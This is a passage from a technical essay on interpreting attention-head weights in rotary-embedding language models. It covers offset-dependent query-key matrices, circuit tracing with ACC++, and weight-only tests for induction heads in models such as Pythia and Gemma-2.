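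The effect appears in the one-plane toy head with frequency 1, whose W_QK has a verb–noun piece of strength 2 and a noun–article piece of strength 1. At position m, the destination direction of the verb–noun piece is cos(m) times the verb direction minus sin(m) times the noun direction. A verb's score with a noun directly before it is 1.08 at every position. The table shows how much of this score comes from each piece, counting positions from 0.

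| Position of noun | Position of verb | First piece | Second piece | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.00 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.45 | 1.53 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.29 | −0.21 | 1.08 |

The words and the distance between them are the same in every row, but moving the pair along by one token can shift the score from one singular component to the other. Someone who identifies signals by singular vector number would see a different mechanism in each row.

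The operators are rotations in the head space, but in the residual stream they can also stretch a vector by up to the condition number. In the toy head, W_K has a condition number of 2, and the source direction of the second piece has length 1 at position 0 and 1.87 at position 2. The singular value σ_i therefore no longer reliably measures how much a piece can contribute at a given position.

How much this matters depends on the planes a signal uses. In a head with 64 planes and a base of 10,000, 27 planes turn by less than 0.1 radians over 20 tokens. Directions that lie mostly in those planes hardly turn within a short prompt, while directions in the fastest planes turn substantially from one token to the next.

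A small change would remove the dependence on absolute position. Instead of rotating both vectors, one can rotate only the source by the offset:

x_destᵀ W_QK M_K(−δ) x_source = x_destᵀ B(δ) x_source.

This also needs only one SVD per head. The destination directions u_i now stay fixed, and the source directions depend only on the distance. In the toy head, the verb–noun piece would account for the whole score of 1.08 in every row of the table. But this version needs one transformation per pair of tokens, while the ACC++ version needs one per token.

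Neither version makes W_QK easier to read without running the model. Applying the operators to token embeddings and then multiplying by W_QK gives W_Eᵀ B(δ) W_E, the same family of token tables as before. ACC++ avoids this problem because it is applied to one prompt at a time, where the positions are known and a forward pass gives the output of every component.

### Smaller circuits

ACC++ also treats each pairing of a component with a singular direction as its own candidate signal, whereas the first version chose components and directions separately. It drops relative attention and uses integrated gradients to measure each candidate's effect on the attention weight itself. This method scales all the scores up from zero in small steps and adds up each candidate's influence along the way. ACC++ then removes the most influential candidates one by one until the attention weight falls below a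 threshold, set between 1.5 and 2.5 times the weight the source would get if attention were uniform.

On indirect object identification, the average circuits shrank in all three models:

| Model | Position encoding | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | learned vectors | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | partial rotary | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
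| Gemma-2 2B | rotary | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Gemma-2 2B has 208 heads and 26 feed-forward layers, so the 688 nodes must include many heads more than once, for different pairs of tokens. On a second task, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, the circuits shrank from 121 nodes to 8.

The large drop in Gemma may not come from the new treatment of rotation, because the other two changes can produce a large reduction on their own. GPT-2 Small, which has no rotation, lost 59% of its nodes, while the partly rotary Pythia lost only 38%. Running ACC++ on Gemma with the old matrices, one per offset, would show how much the new treatment contributes, but the paper reports no such run.

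To check that the smaller circuits still contain what matters, Franco and his co-authors compared them with published circuits and found about the same agreement as for ACC. Deleting the selected signals also changed the models' performance on indirect object identification much more than deleting random signals did. The circuits remain incomplete because ACC++ doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to produce a signal.

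### Comparing circuits between prompts

The dependence on absolute position could affect one of the paper's main findings. The researchers traced circuits for 3,000 prompts, which used 15 wordings and two orders of the names. They described each circuit by its edges and the singular vectors those edges use, then grouped the circuits by similarity. GPT-2's circuits split cleanly by name order, Pythia's grouped mainly by wording, and Gemma's followed neither pattern clearly.

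Different wordings put the names at different positions. A template that opens with "After the lunch," places both names two tokens later than one that opens with "Then,". In a rotary model, this shift alone can change which singular vectors carry a signal, even if the head does the same thing. Reversing the order of the names barely changes which positions they occupy. Part of Pythia's apparent sensitivity to wording could therefore come from the coordinates, although Pythia's partial rotation limits the effect.

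Describing circuits only by their components, or by their edges, avoids the problem, but the researchers found that the templates separated less clearly at these coarser levels. They take the improvement at the finest level as evidence that it captures useful detail, but in the two rotary models the improvement could also reflect position. Repeating the grouping with only the source rotated would distinguish the two explanations. The language groups they found in Gemma need the same check, since translations of a prompt usually differ in length.

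### How many signals have a readable meaning?

To test whether signals were interpretable, the researchers took 13,000 to 22,000 signals per model from 100 prompts. For each signal, they searched a collection of 10,000 texts for the 40 token pairs that activated it most. One language model wrote a short description from these examples. A second model judged whether the description fitted each of 20 top examples and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if its description fitted the top examples significantly more often than the random ones, after correcting for the number of tests.

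| Model | Signals tested | Interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and sparse autoencoder features reach 0.76 in an earlier study with the same kind of test. Passing the test only means that a description does better than chance, so many of the interpretable signals may have vague descriptions.

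The ranking matches the share of dimensions that are rotated, which is none in GPT-2, a quarter in Pythia and all in Gemma. Rotation is a plausible cause. A fixed direction in the rotated coordinates corresponds to a different residual-stream direction at each position, so the top examples for one signal may mix several meanings. The search itself may also be wrong, because its printed formula multiplies the signal by the plain residual vectors, without the position operators. If the code did the same, the search used the wrong directions for both rotary models.

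But comparing three models can't isolate the effect of rotation, because they differ in other ways. Gemma is more than ten times the size of the other two, and its heads have 256 dimensions where theirs have 64, so each signal can spread over many more singular directions. The models also have different training data and vocabularies. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M are closest in size, but the gap of 13 percentage points between them could still come from the training data. A comparison within one model would be more informative. One could sort Gemma's signals by how far their directions turn over the 32-token passages used in the search, and check whether the ones that turn least are easier to describe.

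### Features in place of singular vectors

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention scores with features from sparse autoencoders. They write each residual vector as a sum of features plus a constant vector and an error, then multiply out the score. A destination feature f with activation a and a source feature g with activation c contribute a·c·fᵀ W_QK g. They note in a footnote that rotary embeddings make the linear maps depend on position, and they expect the approach to extend to all common designs. For a given pair of tokens, the extension only requires replacing W_QK with B(δ), and the terms still add up to the exact score. The term from the two constant vectors then varies with the offset, giving a curve like the ones for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B.

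The examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, leave position out. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The heads that carry information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" do so mainly because features for first names in the destination match features for titles in the source. Kamath and colleagues point out that if a text contained several titled names, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, but they leave this to future work. A fixed W_QK can't make that choice from content alone, but B(δ) can because it varies with the offset. They also found that the eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive in heads that respond when a statement fits, such as a banana being yellow, and mostly negative in heads that respond when it doesn't. In a rotary model, that pattern would be guaranteed only at offset 0.

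He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a replacement for a whole attention layer, made of thousands of heads. Only a few heads are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. They report cleaner versions of known behaviours, including induction and attention sinks. One-dimensional outputs make it much easier to read what a head writes, but not where it attends. A replacement for a rotary layer still needs information about distance. If the new heads get it by rotating their queries and keys, each has a family of forms, just like the heads they replace.

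## Which weight-only findings still hold in rotary models?

In the standard rotary design, the rotation acts only between W_Q and W_K. Findings about other weights therefore hold at every offset, as do findings about W_Q or W_K that a rotation can't change. A finding about how particular queries line up with particular keys holds only at the offset used to compute it. The table sorts the main weight-only findings on this basis.

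| Finding | In a rotary model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| what a head writes, including copying tests | holds | the rotation doesn't act on values |
| which residual directions a head can read, and rank at most h | holds | the rotation is invertible and acts after W_Q and W_K |
| h positive and h negative eigenvalues in the symmetric part | holds at every offset | the rotation doesn't change the rank conditions |
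| composition measured with W_Q or W_K alone | holds, with a correction for scale | rotation preserves length |
| any reading of W_QK, if the model rotates only part of each head | holds for the unrotated block | that block is the same at every offset |
| distance preference in the query and key biases | readable, but only part of the head's preference | the rest depends on the residual stream |
| singular vectors, token tables, matching tests and composition scores based on W_QK | hold only at offset 0 | other offsets use other matrices |

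### What a head writes

Rotary embeddings don't rotate values, so the token table W_U W_OV W_E and the copying test on its eigenvalues carry over to rotary models unchanged. The value composition score also carries over, because it multiplies two OV matrices and involves no queries or keys.

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva tested this kind of reading with a method called MAPS. MAPS starts from a relation, such as country to capital, and a list of token pairs that express it. For each head, it uses W_U W_OV W_E to find the tokens whose scores the head raises most when it attends to a given country, and counts how often the capital is among the top 10 (top 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary). They applied MAPS to 20 relations in GPT-2 xl and five rotary models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Phi-2.

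To check the results, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and counted how often each head's output promoted the expected token. In one version of the test, they forced each head to attend only to the relevant word, such as "England". In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from the weights and from the outputs then correlated at 0.71 or more for 16 of 19 relations. When the heads attended normally, most correlations changed little, but the correlation for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. They think some heads perform different operations in different contexts. Rotation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 xl, which doesn't use rotary embeddings, also showed some large drops.

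They also deleted the heads that MAPS had selected for a relation. In one model, this lowered accuracy at naming capitals from 0.97 to 0.00, while deleting random heads lowered it only to 0.95. For naming the year after a given year, deleting the selected heads lowered accuracy from 0.92 to 0.00, and deleting random heads lowered it to 0.87.

That last relation resembles the behaviour of successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or a number into the next one. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports such heads in language models of different architectures and sizes. The heads rely on a shared set of "mod 10" features, which represent a number by its remainder after division by ten. An account of how a head turns one token into the next concerns its OV side, so a model's position encoding doesn't invalidate it.

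MAPS can also describe a head without a list of relations. It selects the tokens whose embeddings W_OV lengthens most, collects the tokens that the head promotes for them, and uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to look for a pattern. This produced descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. In Llama 3.1, where small groups of heads share their keys and values, heads in the same group often implement the same or similar relations, which is to be expected because they share W_V.

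None of these results shows where a head attends, which still depends on B(δ).

The exception is a model that also rotates its values, as in the design that García-Castellanos and colleagues propose. Each value turns with its source's position, and the head's output turns back by the destination's position, so the OV matrix becomes

W_OV(δ) = W_O R(−δ) W_V.

This has the same form as B(δ) and splits into cosine and sine parts in the same way, with the columns of W_O in place of the rows of W_Q. In such a model, a head that copies tokens at offset 0 through a plane of frequency 1 would suppress them at offset 3, where the cosine is −0.99, so every OV finding would need a stated offset.

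### Which directions a head can read

If W_K maps a residual vector to zero, the source's key is zero and stays zero after any rotation, so the head can't respond to that vector in a source, whatever the text or distance. The converse also holds if W_Q has full rank. B(δ) x = 0 means W_Qᵀ R(−δ) W_K x = 0, and since W_Qᵀ and R(−δ) never map a non-zero vector to zero, W_K x must be 0. B(δ) therefore ignores the same source directions at every offset, and the same argument applied to its transpose shows this for destination directions too. Sanyal and colleagues use one half of this result, that rotation can't add a direction for the head to read.

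Both factors have rank h, so every B(δ) has rank h too. If a model's weights have lower rank, h is still an upper limit on the rank of B(δ).

In a rotary model, the weights alone show how much of an earlier component's output a given head can read. This is measured by projecting the component's output directions onto the row space of W_K and computing the share of their squared length that remains. For a random direction, that share would be h/D, which is 2.5% in Mistral-Small-24B (128 of 5,120) and 12.5% in Pythia-70m (64 of 512). A share near zero rules out key composition at all offsets. A large share shows only that the head could use the signal, because W_K may read some directions in its row space hundreds of times more weakly than others.

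### Equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues

O'Desky notes that his theorem about the h positive and h negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part extends to rotary attention. The extension takes only a few steps.

The symmetric part S of B(δ) has at most h positive and at most h negative eigenvalues. The vectors x that B(δ) maps to zero form a space of at least D − h dimensions, and xᵀSx = 0 for all of them. On the space spanned by the eigenvectors of S with positive eigenvalues, xᵀSx is positive for every non-zero x. The two spaces therefore share only the zero vector, so their dimensions add up to at most D, and S has at most h positive eigenvalues. The same argument applies to the negative eigenvalues.

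It remains to show that S has 2h non-zero eigenvalues. Let J be the 2h × D matrix with W_Q stacked on top of W_K. Then

2S = W_Qᵀ R(−δ) W_K + W_Kᵀ R(δ) W_Q = Jᵀ [0, R(−δ); R(δ), 0] J.

The offset δ appears only in the middle matrix, which is invertible for every δ. If J has rank 2h, then S has rank 2h at every offset, which requires h positive and h negative eigenvalues.

If the condition on J fails, the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues can change with offset. The head with W_Q = W_K, used earlier to show how symmetry breaks, fails it because its J has rank only h. With two planes of frequencies 1 and 0.01 and orthogonal rows, the symmetric part has four positive eigenvalues at offset 0. At offset 3 it has two positive and two negative, because the fast plane's cosine has changed sign. For ordinary trained weights, the numbers are the same at every offset.

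The sizes of the eigenvalues and singular values do change with the offset. The participation ratio, (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, summarizes how many directions a head uses in practice. It is close to 1 if one singular value dominates and h if all are equal. O'Desky found a median of 48.5 over his fourteen models. For a rotary head, the ratio computed from the weights alone describes only offset 0. The one-plane head with singular values 0.1 and 0.1 at offset 0 has a ratio of 2 there, but almost exactly 1 after a quarter turn, when its singular values are 1 and 0.01.

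### Composition with W_K alone

The standard score for key composition multiplies W_QK by the earlier head's OV matrix. In a rotary model, the same score at offset δ uses B(δ), and the result can change completely. Take the one-plane head just mentioned, whose weights are

W_Q = [1 0 0; 0 0.1 0] and W_K = [0 0 0.1; 0 1 0],

with a plane frequency of 0.01, so that a quarter turn takes about 157 tokens. Suppose that one earlier head writes only in the noun direction and another writes only in the article direction.

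| Composition score | Head that writes nouns | Head that writes articles |
|---|---|---|
| with W_QK | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| with B(157) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| with W_K alone, at any offset | 1.00 | 0.10 |

By W_QK, the two earlier heads look equally important. At offset 157, only the first has any noticeable effect.

The last row replaces the standard score with

‖W_K W_OV‖ / (‖W_K‖ ‖W_OV‖),

where W_K belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one. Rotation doesn't change the length of any column of W_K W_OV, so the score is the same at every offset. The version with W_Q measures query composition in the same way.

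This score has a different weakness. It depends on how training happened to split each plane's scale between W_Q and W_K, which makes no difference to what the head computes. A measure that avoids both problems is

Σ_b ‖W_Q,b‖² ‖W_K,b W_OV‖²,

where W_Q,b and W_K,b are the two rows that belong to plane b. Any factor moved from one to the other cancels, and the rotation drops out as before. The sum also has a direct meaning. Averaged over a full turn of plane b, the squared size of that plane's share of B(δ) W_OV is exactly half of the plane's term. (The average of Rᵀ P R over all rotations R of a 2 × 2 matrix P that is symmetric, as W_Q,b W_Q,bᵀ is, equals half its trace times the identity.) The measure therefore shows how strongly the later head can respond to the earlier one somewhere in its range, though not at which distance.

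### Models that rotate part of each head

In a partial rotary model such as Pythia, the constant matrix N of the unrotated dimensions can replace W_QK in all the readings that work for non-rotary models. For Pythia-70m, N is the product of W_Q and W_K after dropping the first 16 of each matrix's 64 rows, which are the rotated ones. The balance theorem also applies to N, with 48 eigenvalues of each sign. Repeating O'Desky's sorting of Pythia's heads with N in place of the full product would classify the unrotated block in a way that is valid at every distance.

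N captures more of some heads than others. To estimate its share of a head, one can compare ‖N‖² with ½ Σ_b ‖W_Q,b‖² ‖W_K,b‖², the average squared size of the rotated part over full turns. If the rows were orthogonal and of equal length, N would account for 75% of the sum of the two in Pythia, and for 50% in Phi-1, which rotates half of each head. A head well above its model's baseline puts most of its strength into comparisons that ignore distance. N is a poor summary of heads well below the baseline, which are likely to include previous-token heads, because they depend on the rotated planes.

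N also doesn't determine on its own where the head attends, because the rotated planes add to the same scores. For a given pair of tokens, they can change the score by at most Σ_b |q_b||k_b|, where |q_b| and |k_b| are the lengths of the query and key in plane b. If one source's score from N exceeds another's by more than the sum of the two sources' limits, the first source scores higher overall at any distance.

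### A distance preference in the biases

Pythia's heads also have query and key biases, b_Q and b_K. The appendix to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* gives the full four-term score for this case.

| Term | Depends on |
|---|---|
| x_destᵀ B(δ) x_source | both tokens and the offset |
| x_destᵀ W_Qᵀ R(−δ) b_K | the destination and the offset |
| b_Qᵀ R(−δ) W_K x_source | the source and the offset |
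| b_Qᵀ R(−δ) b_K | the offset only |

The last term is a curve over distance that one can compute for any head in any layer without knowing anything about the residual stream. Layer normalisation doesn't affect it either, because the model adds the biases after normalising. In terms of planes, it equals

Σ_b |b_Q,b| |b_K,b| cos(ω_b δ − φ_b),

plus a constant from any unrotated dimensions, which the softmax cancels. Here φ_b is the angle from the query bias to the key bias in plane b. The permitted changes of basis turn and rescale the biases together with the weights, so the curve is a property of the head.

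Suppose both biases of the two-plane head have length 2 in each plane, and the key bias lies one token's turn ahead of the query bias. The curve is then four times the one in the earlier table for a head that attends one token back, with 8.00 at offset 1 and 6.16 at offset 0. If the other terms were equal for all sources, the previous token would get 6.3 times as much attention as the destination, whatever the words are.

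The bias curve is the only part of a head's distance preference that comes from the weights alone. The average residual vector also contributes to the typical query and key, and measurements on Qwen2.5-7B suggest that its contribution can be larger than that of the biases. A peak at offset 1 in the bias curve is therefore evidence for a previous-token head, but a flat curve isn't evidence against one.

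In the first layer, the other bias terms are readable too. At a given offset, b_Qᵀ R(−δ) W_K W_E is a list with one number per vocabulary token, giving the extra score that token gets as a source at that distance. For 50,000 tokens and a head of dimension 64, each list takes about 3.2 million multiplications, compared with 160 billion for a full token table. Kamoda and colleagues used the corresponding list in GPT-2 to find that one head favours rare tokens. A rotary model with biases has one such list per offset, so a head could favour rare tokens nearby and common ones further away.

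### Findings that need a stated offset

Each of the remaining findings has a replacement that covers offsets other than 0.

The singular vectors of W_QK can combine directions from planes that rotate at different speeds. Each plane has a fixed pairing of two destination directions in W_Q,b with two source directions in W_K,b, and one pair rotates relative to the other at a fixed speed. Reading a rotary head plane by plane keeps this information.

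A token table can also keep some information for all offsets at once. For a destination token t and a source token u, the score at any distance is at most

Σ_b |q_b(t)| |k_b(u)|,

the sum over planes of the query length times the key length. This gives a table of ceilings that needs only half as many multiplications per entry as the usual table. In the two-plane head, the pair that matches best at offset 0 and the pair that matches best one token back both have a ceiling of 2.00, while W_QK gives 2.00 and 1.54. A low ceiling shows that the head never scores the pair highly at any distance. A high one shows only that some choice of angles could produce a high score, and the actual angles may never line up in all planes together.

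Matching tests on eigenvalues need one matrix per offset, but the matrices are small. The table W_Eᵀ B(δ) W_E has as many rows as the vocabulary, and yet its non-zero eigenvalues are those of the h × h matrix

R(−δ) W_K W_E W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ,

because the products XY and YX always have the same non-zero eigenvalues. One computes everything to the right of the rotation once and then changes only the rotation. The same shortcut makes it possible to test the best-known circuit in this field, the induction circuit, in a rotary model.

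### The induction circuit in rotary form

In the earlier example, a text contains "Mrs Potter" at positions p and p + 1 and reaches "Mrs" again at position m. Rotation affects the two heads of the circuit differently.

The previous-token head works at "Potter". It scores "Mrs" with its form at offset 1, and that offset has to win for almost any words. In the first layer, where the inputs are token embeddings, one can check the typical case from the weights. With ē for the average embedding, the curve

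(W_Q ē + b_Q)ᵀ R(−δ) (W_K ē + b_K)

should peak at offset 1 and fall off clearly on both sides. (The biases are zero in models without them.)

The previous-token head then writes W_OV,prev x into the residual stream at "Potter", where x is the vector for "Mrs".

The induction head works at the second "Mrs". Its source is "Potter", so the offset is δ = m − p − 1. It can be 0, if the same token occurs twice in a row, and it can be almost as large as the whole context. For the part of the score that depends on the match between the two copies of "Mrs", the full table over the vocabulary is

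M(δ) = W_Eᵀ B_ind(δ) W_OV,prev W_E = W_Eᵀ W_Q,indᵀ R(−δ) W_K,ind W_OV,prev W_E.

The rows of M(δ) stand for the current token and the columns for the token before the source. An induction head needs large entries on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same, at every offset δ over which it is supposed to work. Elhage and colleagues originally tested for positive eigenvalues in a single matrix of this kind. In a rotary model, that matrix is M(0), which applies only when a token repeats immediately.

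A toy example shows how misleading M(0) can be. Let there be two tokens whose queries point in opposite directions in a single plane, and let the key for "the previous token was t" point the same way as the query of t. If the query and key lengths multiply to 2, then

M(δ) = 2 cos(ωδ) [1, −1; −1, 1],

with eigenvalues 4 cos(ωδ) and 0. The table gives the non-zero eigenvalue for three heads that differ only in the frequency of the plane.

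| Offset δ | ω = 1 | ω = 0.01 | ω = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | −3.96 | 3.998 | 4.00 |
| 50 | 3.86 | 3.51 | 4.00 |
| 200 | 1.95 | −1.66 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | −3.36 | 3.98 |

All three heads pass the test at offset 0 equally well. The first attends to the wrong continuation at offset 3. The second works as an induction head for about 157 tokens and does the opposite for the next 314. Only the third works across a long text.

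In a real head, each diagonal entry is a sum of cosines, one per plane, each with its own angle. An induction head should therefore do its matching in planes that turn little over the context, or in unrotated dimensions if the model has them. Its best angle in a slow plane is also nonzero. For example, the slow plane of the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B turns by 1.68 radians over the full context, so a match that starts aligned there would end at −0.11 of its full strength. If the key instead starts 0.84 radians ahead of the query, the match starts at 0.67, peaks at full strength mid-context and returns to 0.67 at the end. W_QK would show only the starting value, two thirds of the full strength.

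### Testing the match at sampled offsets

The eigenvalue shortcut applies directly. For each pair of an earlier and a later head, one computes the h × h matrix

G = W_K,ind W_OV,prev W_E W_Eᵀ W_Q,indᵀ

once. The non-zero eigenvalues of M(δ) are those of R(−δ) G. One can then compute the usual ratio of summed eigenvalues to summed absolute values at a few dozen offsets. The offsets should include 0 to 8, where the fast planes matter most, and random values up to the length of the context, not just the powers of two that ρ uses.

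The sum of the eigenvalues alone is cheap enough to compute at every offset. It equals the sum of the diagonal of M(δ), and in terms of the 2 × 2 block of G that belongs to plane b, it is

Σ_b [cos(ω_b δ)(g11 + g22) + sin(ω_b δ)(g21 − g12)].

Two numbers per plane therefore give the whole curve. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers of eight 256-dimensional heads, which gives 20,800 pairs of one head from an earlier layer and one from a later layer. Once the matrices G are available, computing the curve for every pair at 8,192 offsets would take about 44 billion multiplications, fewer than filling a single token table for a vocabulary of 50,000.

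A high sum doesn't have to mean matching, because a term that raises every entry in a row also raises the diagonal. It is safer to subtract the average entry:

a(δ) = (average diagonal entry of M(δ)) − (average entry of M(δ)).

This is how much higher a correct source scores than a random source at the same distance. The average entry is ēᵀ B_ind(δ) W_OV,prev ē, where ē is again the average embedding, so the correction takes very little computation. In real text, the correct source and the other candidates are at different distances, so how the average entry varies with distance also matters. If it is more than a(δ) higher at some other offset than at the correct one, the head may attend to the wrong place even though it matches tokens correctly at each offset taken separately.

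In Pythia, part of the test can be run without choosing an offset δ. If we replace B_ind(δ) with the unrotated block N, we get a single matching matrix that applies at every distance, and we can run the original test on it unchanged.

One can check the prediction from such a test by running the model on repeated random sequences of several lengths. If a(δ) falls below zero beyond some offset, the head's induction score should drop sharply for repeats longer than that offset.

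The matrix M(δ) is less accurate because it ignores layer normalisation and assumes that one head supplies all the information about the previous token. Summing the OV matrices of several previous-token heads, each weighted by its attention to the previous token, would avoid the second simplification, but measuring that attention requires running the model.

### Published tests

No published study appears to have computed M(δ) for a rotary model. The closest weight-only result is Bento's correlation between ρ and induction scores. It covers only the induction head, so it can't show whether that head matches tokens through an earlier head's output.

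The best template for such a study comes from networks that put position in the residual stream. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small attention-only masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. They split each induction head's score into terms, one for each pairing of a component that contributes to the query with one that contributes to the key. The hidden token can't supply the query itself, so both the query and the key have to come from earlier heads that carry information about a neighbouring token. In all the induction heads they selected from six models, the term in which the same earlier head feeds both the query and the key reached 2.7 to 8.3, and every other term stayed below 2.4. Deleting the earlier heads also reduced induction, which supports the weight analysis.

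In a rotary version of these models, each of those terms would become a function of the offset δ, which could be negative because the answer may come later in the text. Changing the sign of δ leaves the cosine parts unchanged and flips the sign of the sine parts. Catruna and Radoi found that their two-layer models copied almost equally well from earlier and later text, with scores of 4.13 and 4.07. A rotary model could do this with a single head only if the sine parts contributed little to the match. One could check this prediction directly in the weights.

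In their study, they also avoided the problem of layer normalisation by replacing the text-dependent scale with a constant and briefly retraining the models. The two-layer models kept nearly the same perplexity, but their induction score fell from 4.13 to 3.67. The retrained models are therefore similar to the originals but not identical.

A weight-only test for induction heads in a large rotary model would need a list of known induction heads to compare against. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) provides one for Gemma-2 2B. The strongest is head 0 of layer 15, with an induction score of 0.94, and heads in layers 4, 17 and 22 also stand out. The study ranks heads by a measure computed from web text, and head 0 of layer 15 comes third out of 208. Over all heads, the measure's correlation with the induction score is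 0.45. A test based on M(δ) would be useful if it did at least as well without any text.

Such a test would also have an advantage over watching the model on ordinary text, because the strongest induction head does little until a sequence repeats. For that reason, it ranks 203rd of 208 in another of the study's measures, taken over individual occurrences of tokens. The head in layer 4 is the natural place to start because only 32 heads come before it. The token embeddings are therefore likely to approximate its inputs better than they approximate the inputs of the head in layer 22, which reads the output of 176 earlier heads and 22 feed-forward layers.
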